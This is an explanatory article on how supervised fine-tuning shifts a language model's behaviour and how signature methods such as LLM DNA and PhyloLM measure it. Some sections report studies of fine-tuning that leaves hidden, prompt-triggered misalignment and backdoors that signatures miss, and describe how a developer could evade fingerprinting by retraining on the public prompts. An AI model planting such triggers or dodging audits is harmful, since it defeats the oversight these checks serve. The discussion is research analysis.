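# How much supervised fine-tuning changes a language model's behavioural signature, and what survives small runs

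## What fine-tuning changes and what a signature measures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to teach a model a speciality such as mathematics, or to change its tone. A run may use anywhere from ten examples to several million. After a small run (at most about 20,000 examples), the model usually still resembles the one it came from, and several research groups now measure that resemblance. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe each model by a short vector computed from its answers. They want to use these vectors to trace how security flaws pass from a model to its descendants, and to check that people who adapt a model keep to its licence.

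### From base model to tuned model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, billions of numbers arranged mostly in matrices, determine those probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the weights in small steps over an enormous body of text, making the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may follow a question with a list of further questions instead of an answer.

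SFT trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on different data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives both objectives. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the corpus, and SFT minimises the average of −log p(y | x) over pairs of a prompt x and an answer y. Up to a constant, the SFT objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of example answers and the model's own distribution, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Training therefore moves the model towards everything that makes the example answers probable, including their length, layout and stock phrases, so a thousand maths solutions teach a way of writing as well as some maths.

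In full-parameter fine-tuning every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a frozen matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA,

where B is m by r, A is r by n, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r is far smaller than m or n. Full fine-tuning has mn adjustable numbers per matrix and LoRA has r(m + n). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is about 16.8 million against 8,192 at rank 1. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the LoRA model is exactly the old model.

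Full fine-tuning and LoRA can reach the same test score while changing the weights differently. Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed the weight matrices into their main axes (singular vectors) before and after tuning. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing axes, while LoRA often added strong new ones, nearly perpendicular to all the existing ones, which they call intruder dimensions. When they shrank these new axes after training, the model predicted pretraining-style text better and lost little performance on the new task, so the axes were causing some of the damage to older abilities. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes the phenomenon as widely replicated.

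Measuring how much fine-tuning changes a model requires a "before", and studies use different kinds of model for it. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, began with models that had received no training after pretraining. Wu and colleagues began with Llama3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, also began with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but call it "our base model". "Starting model" is a safer term for whatever existed just before the run under study. The difference matters when comparing distances, because a thousand examples may have to teach a true base model to answer questions at all, whereas an instruct model is already an assistant and the same number of examples adjusts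 it.

### Four places to look for a change

An investigator can compare the starting model and the tuned model in four places.

- **Weights.** Subtract one set of matrices from the other and take the size of the difference. This requires both sets of weights, and matching architectures.
- **Activations.** Feed both models the same text and compare the internal numbers that each layer produces.
- **Output probabilities.** Give both models the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token, for instance by KL divergence.
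- **Generated text.** Let both models write, then compare the answers or score them on a test. This works even for a model reachable only through a paid interface.

A change can be large in one of these and small in another. For example, a small fine-tuning run by Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model's answers to contest problems. They tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, using 1,000 hard questions, mostly mathematical, with worked solutions written by a Google model. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, without the extra techniques they also apply when the model answers.

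In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) then asked how little of the model has to change for this. They used the same starting model and a revised version of the same dataset, and compared a full-parameter run with a LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible, on every layer. The LoRA run trained less than 0.03% as many parameters as the full run.

| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full-parameter |
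|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

So a change confined to one direction per matrix recovered between 73% and 90% of the full run's gain. The number of adjustable parameters limits the shape of a weight change but not its size, since a rank-1 addition can be as strong as training makes it. The AIME figure also rests on very few problems, with 8 extra correct answers compared with 11 for the full run. Before any fine-tuning, the starting model got 8 problems right in one study and 7 in the other (Ward and colleagues used a version of the contest without figures), which gives some idea of how much a score can vary without training.

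*The Imitation Game* (2026) compared a model's output probabilities before and after SFT on reasoning data derived from computer code. At 78.9% of token positions, the tuned model's choice was already the earlier model's first choice, so these positions count as unshifted. Only 5.5% were fully shifted. The two models therefore agree on most tokens, but each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early disagreement can change the rest of an answer. If each position had an independent 5.5% chance of being fully shifted, only about one in 300 answers of 100 tokens would have no fully shifted positions. Shifts surely aren't independent, so this figure is only illustrative.

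Weights can also change a lot without changing behaviour. If the hidden units in a layer are reordered along with their connections, the weight matrices look completely different, but the model computes exactly the same function. Fine-tuning does not reorder units like this, but the example shows why a given distance in weights does not correspond to a fixed distance in behaviour. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, give much the same reason for studying activations instead.

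In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used a toy problem to test which of these quantities best tracks a change in what a model can do. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, tuned it further on the digits alone, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Across many runs, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in that loss. The size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and the size of the activation change for 52% to 55%. For language models, KL divergence accounted for only 71%.

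That is a strong result for output probabilities, but it has not always replicated. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison on two language models. On one dataset, larger divergence went with more forgetting. On another, of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Neither pattern is firm, since each correlation is based on six runs, but measuring divergence on the training task is not a substitute for testing the abilities themselves.

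The measured change depends on the inputs as much as on where it is measured. Huan and colleagues tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on maths alone and measured how far its average activations moved, after reducing them to two main directions. With worked reasoning in the training answers, the shift was 19.2 on maths questions and 38.2 on tasks such as conversation and instruction following. Activations may vary more on some kinds of text than on others, so the ratio deserves little weight. Still, measuring only on maths questions, the obvious choice after maths training, would have missed the larger shift.

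### Signatures and distances

A behavioural signature is a vector computed from a model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts. Write s(f) for the signature of model f, a list of L numbers. The usual distance between two models f and g is the Euclidean one,

d(f, g) = √[(s₁(f) − s₁(g))² + … + (s_L(f) − s_L(g))²].

The outputs may be written answers, as in the LLM DNA of Wu and colleagues, or probabilities. Harada and colleagues record the log-probabilities that each model assigns to 150 questions from each of 13 tasks, which gives a vector of 1,950 numbers. Either way, the prompts and the method of turning outputs into numbers must be the same for every model, or the distance will partly reflect differences in procedure.

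Signature distances have arbitrary units, so a distance of 0.7 in one scheme can't be compared with 0.7 in another. Even within one scheme, it means little without reference points. The lower reference point is the noise floor, which is the distance between two signatures taken from the same unchanged model. A useful upper reference point is the distance between models with no common ancestry.

### Three questions that need separate evidence

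Writers may use the distance between a starting model and its fine-tuned version to draw conclusions about how far the model moved, how that movement depends on the amount of training data, and which traits stayed the same. They often don't distinguish between these three conclusions. Wu and colleagues, who tuned one model on 10 to 10,000 maths examples, use a single set of vectors for all three.

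Measuring how far a model moved requires the two signatures and the reference points just described. A claim about how the amount of data affects that movement also requires a series of runs that differ only in the number of examples, because the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the choice of examples affect the outcome too. In the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, training on a pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over training on their selected 1,000, but cruder ways of picking 1,000 from that pool lowered AIME results by around 30% on average, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The effect of adding data may also depend on where the change is measured. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that the number of intruder dimensions in LoRA-tuned weights grew in proportion to the size of the dataset up to a point and then levelled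 off, but answers or test scores may not level off at the same point.

Whether traits survive is the hardest thing to tell from the distance between two signatures, because the distance adds up the differences on every prompt. Suppose a signature has 100 numbers, one per prompt. Ninety-eight prompts are everyday questions, scored from 0 to 1 by how formal the answer is. The other two are requests for help with something dangerous, scored 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. Before fine-tuning, the model refuses both.

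Fine-tuning could change this model in two ways. Model A answers every everyday question exactly as before but no longer refuses anything. Its distance from the original is √2, about 1.4. Model B still refuses both dangerous requests but is slightly more formal, by 0.2 on each everyday question. Its distance is √(98 × 0.04), about 2.0. Model A is therefore closer to the original than Model B, even though A lost an entire trait and B kept both nearly intact. The largest possible distance on this scale is 10, so both changes would count as small.

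Real runs do affect traits differently in this way. After the maths-only training by Huan and colleagues, the model's score on MATH500 rose from 60.4% to 85.0%, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Checking whether instruction following survived therefore requires testing it directly before and after training.

### What "latent" means

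Such a test can still miss a latent trait, a disposition that may appear only under some prompts or only after further training. The disposition may come from pretraining or from an earlier round of tuning.

The effect of fine-tuning can depend on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it general questions unrelated to cooking. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the sampled answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways the recipes never taught, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. A signature built from prompts that never mention fish or the sea would not detect this change, however many prompts it used.

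The same group tested whether later harmless training removes such a disposition. They first tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which makes it broadly misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. After this, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. A small effect remained when the prompt asked for the reply to be formatted as Python code. The rate was 0.41% (roughly ten answers in 2,400), about ten times higher than without that instruction, while the original GPT-4o stayed at zero.

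Ji and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier dispositions return with further training. They tuned two models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews lost their positivity fastest at first, and then more slowly. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a rebound towards the behaviour learned in pretraining. The sentiment score alone isn't enough to show that, because it measures how positive the reviews are and not how closely the model matches its base. Their other experiment tested the idea more directly by saving successive versions of a model during SFT and training each version on the answers of another. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the narrowest gap was 0.1719 against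 0.1721.

A second round of training can also teach a trait from nothing, so a test for a surviving trait needs a control, which is a comparable model that never had the trait and is given the same second round. If the tuned model regains the trait after markedly fewer examples than the control needs to acquire it, that is evidence that part of the trait had remained.

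## Extracting a signature from a model's answers

Wu and colleagues compute their behavioural signature, LLM DNA, with a procedure they call RepTrace. It needs only a model's written answers, so it can compare models with different architectures and tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens). Adding a model to the collection doesn't change the existing signatures, whereas EmbedLLM, an earlier method, learns its vectors for a fixed set of models and has to relearn them when the set grows.

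### From 600 answers to 128 numbers

The prompts come from six public test sets. SQuAD has questions about passages, CommonsenseQA about everyday knowledge, and ARC-Challenge about school science. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, HellaSwag has the beginnings of descriptions to continue, and Winogrande has sentences with an ambiguous reference. Wu and colleagues take 100 random items from each set and give every model the same 600 prompts in the same order, without marking the answers as right or wrong.

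1. The model writes one answer to each prompt. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, with two adjustments: a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which rules out the least likely ones.
2. A sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector. The encoder is a separate model, trained so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The default is Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the released software keeps the first 64 numbers of each vector.
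3. RepTrace joins the 600 vectors end to end, which gives 600 × 64 = 38,400 numbers.
4. It multiplies this long vector by a fixed matrix of random numbers, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The matrix has 128 rows, so the result is 128 numbers. These are the model's DNA.

Wu and colleagues use an encoder because a comparison of strings would treat "holiday" and "vacation" as completely different answers.

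A toy example with two prompts and two-dimensional embeddings shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder turns model f's two answers into (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Model g differs from f only in its second answer, which has embedding (1, 0), and model h differs from f only in its first, which has embedding (0, 1). Suppose also that the random matrix has rows (0.5, −0.9, 0.3, 0.8) and (−0.7, 0.2, 1.1, −0.4). The first number in f's signature is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

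| Model | Joined embeddings | Signature | Distance from f before projection | Distance from f after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.68, −0.10) | 0 | 0 |
| g | (0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 0.0) | (0.16, 0.66) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| h | (0.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.8) | (−0.08, 0.54) | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The projection made two equal distances slightly unequal. It also mixed the prompts together. Model g changed only its second answer and model h only its first, but both numbers in the signature changed each time, so you can't tell from the signature which answer changed.

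### What the projection preserves

In the theory behind RepTrace, a model is a function f that takes an input string x and returns a list of scores, one for every possible output string. Wu and colleagues cap the length of the strings so that there are finitely many. The distance between two models is then

d_H(f, g) = √[ Σ μ(x) · ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ],

where the sum runs over all inputs and μ(x) is the probability of input x. A vector τ counts as the DNA of a model if there are constants 0 < c₁ < c₂ such that, for every pair of models,

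c₁ · d_H(f, g) ≤ ‖τ_f − τ_g‖ ≤ c₂ · d_H(f, g).

Mathematicians call a map with this property bi-Lipschitz. The right-hand inequality ensures that similar models get similar signatures, and the left-hand one keeps the signatures of different models apart.

To prove that such vectors exist, Wu and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It concerns K points in a space with any number of dimensions. A random linear projection to L dimensions will, with high probability, keep every distance between them within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided L is at least of the order of log K / ε². Setting ε = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁) gives their bound on the length of the signature:

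L = O( [(c₂ + c₁)/(c₂ − c₁)]² · log K ).

Halving the distortion therefore takes four times as many numbers, but the required L grows slowly as models are added. Wu and colleagues tested 305 models. Increasing that to the 2.5 million they count on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, would multiply the required L by only about 2.6.

The bound leaves out a constant factor, so the error at L = 128 has to be calculated directly. A Gaussian projection to L numbers typically changes a distance by a fraction of about 1/√(2L), which is 6% at L = 128. (At L = 2 it is around half, so the toy example works partly because its matrix is convenient.) At L = 128, the worst error among the 46,360 pairs that 305 models can form would be around 25%. Errors of that size hardly matter for telling a Llama from a Falcon, but they can matter when comparing two fine-tuned versions of one model whose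 distances from that model differ by 5%.

The guarantee also covers only a finite set of models chosen without reference to the matrix. Reducing 38,400 numbers to 128 discards at least 38,272 directions. Two models whose answers differed only along those directions would have identical signatures, though this is very unlikely to happen by accident.

There is a wider gap between the theorem and the procedure. The theorem is about scores for every possible output on every possible input, and RepTrace uses the embedding of one answer to each of 600 prompts. Wu and colleagues partly bridge this with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over t random prompts can stray from the true average:

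P( |average squared distance − d_H²| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2tε²/C²),

where C is the largest possible squared distance on one prompt. For embeddings of length 1, C is 4, and with 600 prompts the average is within about 0.22 of the true value with 95% probability. That is a worst-case figure, but it is a coarse one for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, where the whole difference may be smaller. The inequality also deals only with the choice of prompts. It doesn't cover whatever meaning the encoder misses, or the randomness in a sampled answer.

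### The inheritance property

Wu and colleagues prove two properties of LLM DNA, which they name after biology. The one relevant to fine-tuning is inheritance, which they describe in the main text as meaning that operations such as fine-tuning produce descendants with similar DNA. In their conference slides, they summarise it as small changes, such as fine-tuning, leading to small shifts.

The theorem in their appendix is narrower. It shows that a small change in what the model does gives a small change in its signature. For any signature tolerance ε_τ, there is a threshold δ_H such that, if d_H(f₁, f₂) < δ_H, then the signatures of f₁ and f₂ lie within ε_τ of each other. The one-line proof sets δ_H = ε_τ/c₂ and applies the right-hand inequality from the definition.

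The appendix defines an "evolution" as any operation that moves a model by less than δ_H, and names fine-tuning, distillation (training on another model's outputs) and reinforcement learning as examples. The proof does not show that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour only slightly, so whether a given run stays below the threshold has to be tested. A run that taught a model to answer every prompt with the same word would move it a long way, and the theorem would not apply.

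Genetic determinism is the converse, that models with similar signatures behave similarly. It follows from the left-hand inequality in the same way, with δ_τ = c₁ε_H. But "similarly" refers to an average over inputs. Suppose one of two models has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 10,000. If the squared difference between the models is 1 on those prompts and 0 elsewhere, d_H is only 0.01.

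Auditors can still use signatures to decide which descendants of a flawed model to inspect first, as Wu and colleagues propose, but they then have to test for the flaw itself.

### How PhyloLM compares models

The main rival in Wu and colleagues' tests is PhyloLM, which uses many short samples where RepTrace uses one long one. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. A prompt plays the part of a gene, and the token that a model produces next plays the part of an allele, one of the variants of that gene. Asking the model many times gives an estimate of P(a|g), the share of its answers to prompt g that begin with a. The similarity of two models is

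S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[ Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)² ],

with each sum running over all prompts and all variants, and the distance is −log S. For example, take a single prompt with two possible continuations. If one model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time and the other 60% and 40%, then S is 0.56/0.595 = 0.94 and the distance is 0.06.

Models with different tokenizers may split the same word differently, so Yax and colleagues compare the first four characters of the output instead of the first token. "Biden" then counts as "Bide" whether a model produces it as one token or two. Their prompts are fragments of mathematical text or computer code, cut off between the 20th and 100th character. A good fragment leaves the continuation moderately open. If every model continues it identically, it can't separate them, and if no two models ever agree, all distances are at their maximum.

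Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model. Using more prompts made the results more stable. Using too few samples made all models look unrelated, because two models rarely produce the same token on a single try. With these settings, they correctly reconstructed the family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B. The distances between models predicted scores on standard tests, with an average correlation of 0.68.

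PhyloLM compares only the beginnings of answers, so it could miss the difference between two models that open identically and then say opposite things. Its distances may also be less consistent than its family trees suggest. In a study of 30 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.60 between two PhyloLM distance matrices.

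### Telling related models from unrelated ones

Wu and colleagues tested their signatures on 305 models from 153 organisations. They took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's "model tree", which records the model each developer started from, and added 83 random pairs, which they assumed were unrelated. They trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups) on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the other 20%. They then repeated the experiment using only models that share the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen models.

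AUC in the table is the probability that the classifier gives a random related pair a higher score than a random unrelated pair, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Under the "same developer" rule, two models count as related if the same organisation released both.

| Method | Accuracy, all models | AUC, all models | Accuracy, one tokenizer | AUC, one tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 59.3% | 0.606 | 42.8% | 0.500 |
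| PhyloLM | 74.2% | 0.788 | 75.5% | 0.760 |
| LLM DNA, Qwen3 encoder | 91.9% | 0.979 | 83.4% | 0.926 |
| LLM DNA, BGE encoder | 93.4% | 0.992 | 86.9% | 0.944 |
| LLM DNA, MPNet encoder | 93.2% | 0.990 | 86.6% | 0.960 |

This is good evidence that the signatures carry information about ancestry, but the precise figures are less reliable. The test set was a fifth of the 166 pairs, or about 33, so one pair changes the accuracy by three percentage points, and the three encoders differ by the equivalent of half a pair. Wu and colleagues also split the data by pair rather than by model, so the same popular model may appear in both training and test pairs, which would help the classifier. PhyloLM was at some disadvantage too, because its inventors designed it to draw family trees and predict test scores, and Wu and colleagues say that detecting relations suits their own method.

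The test with a single tokenizer is more relevant here because it is closer to the problem of telling a fine-tuned model from its near relatives. It is also less balanced. Random guessing had a precision of 0.68, which suggests that about 68% of the test pairs were related, so always answering "related" would have done equally well. PhyloLM barely beat that baseline. LLM DNA beat it by 15 to 19 points, although the results varied by 8 to 9 points between repetitions.

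Wu and colleagues argue that many of the pairs counted as their classifier's false positives are real relationships missing from the model tree. Of the 15 examples they list, nine pair one Qwen model with another, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. These models come from one developer and probably share much of their training data. But Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are separate generations, and neither is a fine-tuned version of the other, so calling them related uses the word for more than descent. Three other examples, including Falcon-7B-Instruct paired with a Qwen coding model, link models from different developers with no obvious connection and look like ordinary mistakes.

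LLM DNA signatures also hold some information about what a model is good at, since they help with model routing, a task unrelated to ancestry in which a system decides which of many models should answer each question. When Wu and colleagues routed questions using the signatures, 67.2% went to a model that answered correctly. The figure was 66.5% for EmbedLLM, which learned its vectors on that same task, and 60.7% for always using the best single model.

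### Choosing the settings

Computing a signature requires choosing the prompts, the encoder, the number of dimensions, whether to use a chat template, and the temperature. Signatures are comparable only if all these settings are identical, and even the defaults have changed. Version 1.0.2 of Wu and colleagues' software, from November 2026, comes with a warning that vectors from the earlier public version are incompatible and that users must recompute them.

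Related models can be detected even with meaningless prompts. When Wu and colleagues replaced all 600 prompts with strings of 100 random words, the Qwen3 version of the classifier reached 94.9% accuracy, slightly more than with real questions. No model can have memorised answers to random words, but a change in how a model responds to them is of little interest to someone who wants to know whether it still answers medical questions carefully.

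Wu and colleagues also computed the distances between models twice, once with 200 prompts from SQuAD and CommonsenseQA and once with 200 from HellaSwag and Winogrande. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78. Their conclusion that the structure of the signatures doesn't depend on the prompts is too strong, because one set of distances accounts for only about 61% of the variation in the other. Most of the pairs were presumably unrelated models, so the correlation doesn't show much about whether two prompt sets would agree on the much smaller distance between a model and its fine-tuned version. To measure that distance, it seems wiser to use prompts that resemble the model's intended use and repeat the measurement with a second set. RepTrace adds up squared differences without dividing by the number of prompts, so distances are comparable only when that number stays the same. With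 600 prompts, they would be about 2.4 times as large as with 100 similar ones.

**Encoder.** A small encoder seems to be enough. MPNet, with 0.1 billion parameters, did at least as well in both tests above as the default encoder, which has 8 billion. Distances from different encoders had rank correlations above 0.75. A bigger concern is that an encoder may respond to wording as well as meaning. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, argue that surface features of a response can change when someone adapts or deploys a model, even if the meaning stays the same. Their method sorts open-ended answers into a fixed set of decisions before comparing them, which is better for ignoring changes in style but worse for detecting them.

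**Dimension.** Accuracy in the relation test improved as Wu and colleagues raised L from 4 to 128, then levelled off. They warn that a much larger collection of models may need a higher L. *DistDNA* (2026), which tests methods for identifying a model from randomly sampled answers, compared LLM DNA at 128, 512 and 1,024 dimensions and got the best average results at 512. Researchers tend to choose the dimension by trial. *ABLE* (2026), which applies the same kind of random projection to vectors describing how each word of a prompt influences a model, also chooses it by performance on later tasks. For comparing one model with its own fine-tuned versions, it is simpler to skip the projection. Storing 38,400 numbers for a handful of models takes little space, and skipping the projection removes the 6% error.

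**Chat template.** A chat template adds the markers that instruction-tuned models learn to expect around each message. Leaving the template out raised accuracy by one to three percentage points, depending on the encoder, which is less than one test pair. Wu and colleagues suggest that leaving it out makes the comparison fairer, since base models have no template. Yax and colleagues analysed chat models separately because chat interfaces add hidden text to the prompt, so two models may not be completing the same thing. Version 0.2.3 of the software from Wu and colleagues left templates off by default, and version 1.0.2 turns them on. If the starting model and the tuned model are both chat models with the same template, the fairness argument no longer applies, and keeping the template on measures the behaviour that users will see. If the starting model is a base model, it makes more sense to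 leave the template off for both.

**Temperature.** At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so an unchanged model should give the same answers each time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. But fine-tuning can change many probabilities without changing which token is most likely, and a temperature of 0 hides those changes. Sampling at 0.7 can reveal them, but it raises the noise floor. The software's random seed fixes only the choice of prompts and the projection matrix, not the sampling of answers.

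Other response-based methods deal with this by asking each question several times. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) describes a signature built from r independent answers per prompt. Averaging r embeddings cuts the random variance by a factor of r, so five answers would leave a fifth of it but take five times as much computation. Mathematical guarantees can require far more answers. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) used 1,397 per prompt in its simulations for a set of 25 models. Log-likelihood vectors avoid sampling, but they require access to the model's probabilities.

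### Evasion, contamination and unlabelled coordinates

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no defence against deliberate evasion. A developer who knew the 600 prompts could copy a model, then hide the copy's origin by training it to answer those prompts differently. Keeping the prompts secret or drawing new ones for each investigation would help, and a much larger set would take more training to evade. The public defaults lack this protection because anyone can download the prompts and the projection matrix.

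Contamination is a risk because the six test sets have been public for years, and some models have probably seen the questions during pretraining. Two unrelated models that memorised the same answers would look more alike than they are. Wu and colleagues cite the random-word results as evidence that contamination matters little, which is a fair reply when the goal is to detect related models. They add that some commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude, may reject random strings, so random words can't replace the test questions for every model.

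They also concede that their definition gives no meaning to any part of the vector, but speculate that some stretches may encode traits such as mathematical reasoning. That is unlikely because each of RepTrace's 128 numbers is a random mixture of all 600 answers, so changing a single answer will normally change all of them. A different random seed would give the same model 128 entirely different numbers but roughly preserve its distances to other models. A trait encoded in coordinates 20 to 30 under one seed would have no reason to be there under another.

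## Reading the distances after 10 to 10,000 training examples

Wu and colleagues ran one experiment on how the amount of fine-tuning data affects LLM DNA. They trained four versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, updating every weight, on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, Nvidia's collection of maths problems with worked solutions. They then calculated the distance between each tuned model's signature and the original model's. The distance was 0.69 after 10 examples and 0.80 after 10,000.

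They point out that Llama 3 came out before the dataset did, so the model can't have seen it in pretraining. But the style of the solutions was probably familiar, because Nvidia generated them with Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from the same developer. Solutions written by people or by an unrelated model might have moved the signature further.

They conclude that the distance grows with the amount of data, steeply over the first ten examples and then slowly. They also conclude that the overall structure of the signature stays stable. When they draw each signature as a pattern of dark and light, most of the pattern looks the same before and after tuning. From this they suggest that fine-tuning "alters local traits while leaving inherited, intrinsic behaviors largely intact".

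Wu and colleagues go further in their conference slides, writing that inherited traits persist "even through extensive fine-tuning", although 10,000 examples is a small run. They also report that some dimensions of the signature shift significantly after training on maths.

### Missing training details

Wu and colleagues don't give the learning rate, the batch size or the number of passes through the data. They list settings only for extracting signatures. Their software's documentation also omits these details and mentions no fine-tuning script.

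These details could change the shape of the curve. Suppose the batch size was 8 and each model saw its data once. The ten-example model then took 2 training steps and the 10,000-example model took 1,250. If every model instead took 1,250 steps, the ten-example model saw each example 1,000 times and probably memorised all ten. A distance of 0.69 would be very surprising after 2 ordinary steps, but not after 1,250. Neither design isolates the effect of the number of examples, because the first also varies the number of training steps and the second also varies how often each example is repeated.

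The number of runs is also unclear. Wu and colleagues say they ran all applicable experiments on five random seeds and report means and standard deviations, but they give no standard deviation for the fine-tuning distances. With ten examples, the choice of examples could matter a great deal, since ten geometry problems with long solutions might have a different effect from ten short sums.

Rounding also complicates the distances. To save memory, Wu and colleagues automatically round the weights of models larger than 7 billion parameters to 8 bits before generating answers, and Llama3-8B-Instruct is just above that limit. A few training steps change each weight very slightly, and rounding removes some of these changes and enlarges others. The distances are therefore probably between rounded versions of the models rather than the models as trained.

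### How far an unchanged model moves

Because RepTrace samples its answers, even an unchanged model has a nonzero noise floor. Wu and colleagues don't report one for Llama3-8B-Instruct, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.69 comes from training. (The calculations from here to the end of the section are this reference's own.)

Let m_f be the average signature of model f over infinitely many extractions, and let e_f be the random error in a single extraction. The measured signature is then m_f + e_f. Two extractions from the same model differ only in their errors, so on average

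floor² = 2 · E‖e_f‖²,

where E stands for the expected value. For a starting model f and a tuned model g, the expected squared distance is

E‖s(f) − s(g)‖² = ‖m_f − m_g‖² + E‖e_f‖² + E‖e_g‖².

There are no cross terms because the errors are independent and average to zero. If the two models' answers are equally variable, the last two terms add up to floor², which gives

observed² ≈ true² + floor².

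The published distances then imply different true shifts for different floors.

| Noise floor | True shift, 10 examples | True shift, 10,000 examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.40 | – |

If the measurements have no noise, ten examples produced 86% of the shift that 10,000 did. If sampling noise alone produces a distance of 0.69, ten examples produced none of the shift, and the steep initial rise that Wu and colleagues describe is entirely noise. They treat the distance at zero examples as 0, which is the distance between a signature and itself. The curve should instead start at the distance between two separate extractions from the untuned model.

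The distance could still rise sharply early on, because a few large training steps can change the layout and opening phrases of every answer, and later examples mostly teach the same changes again. But the two published distances are about equally consistent with the first ten examples having no effect.

The evidence that the distance grows at all is somewhat better. Even a floor of 0.69 leaves a true shift of about 0.40 after 10,000 examples, provided training didn't make the answers more variable. But the distances also vary by chance. If sampling noise spreads evenly over the 128 numbers and accounts for most of the distance, each distance would vary by about 0.04 from one extraction to the next, and the difference between two distances by nearly 0.06. The rise of 0.11 is therefore about two standard deviations. Four distances unrelated to training would also come out in rising order one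 time in 24. The larger run probably did move the model further, but a single series of four runs can't establish the shape of the curve. Harada and colleagues, who compared runs of 1,000 and 20,000 examples on many models, have far better data for that.

Using more prompts wouldn't remove the floor, and the bound from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for it. Sampled answers differ even between identical models, so as the number of prompts grows, the average squared difference settles at the noise level instead of zero.

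Averaging r answers per prompt does reduce the floor, and the relation becomes

observed² ≈ true² + floor²/r,

where "floor" still means the floor with one answer. With five answers per prompt, the ten-example distance would stay at 0.69 if there was no noise to begin with. It would fall to 0.53 if the floor was 0.50, and to 0.31 if the floor was 0.69. So 3,000 answers from each of two models would be enough to tell whether ten examples really moved this one.

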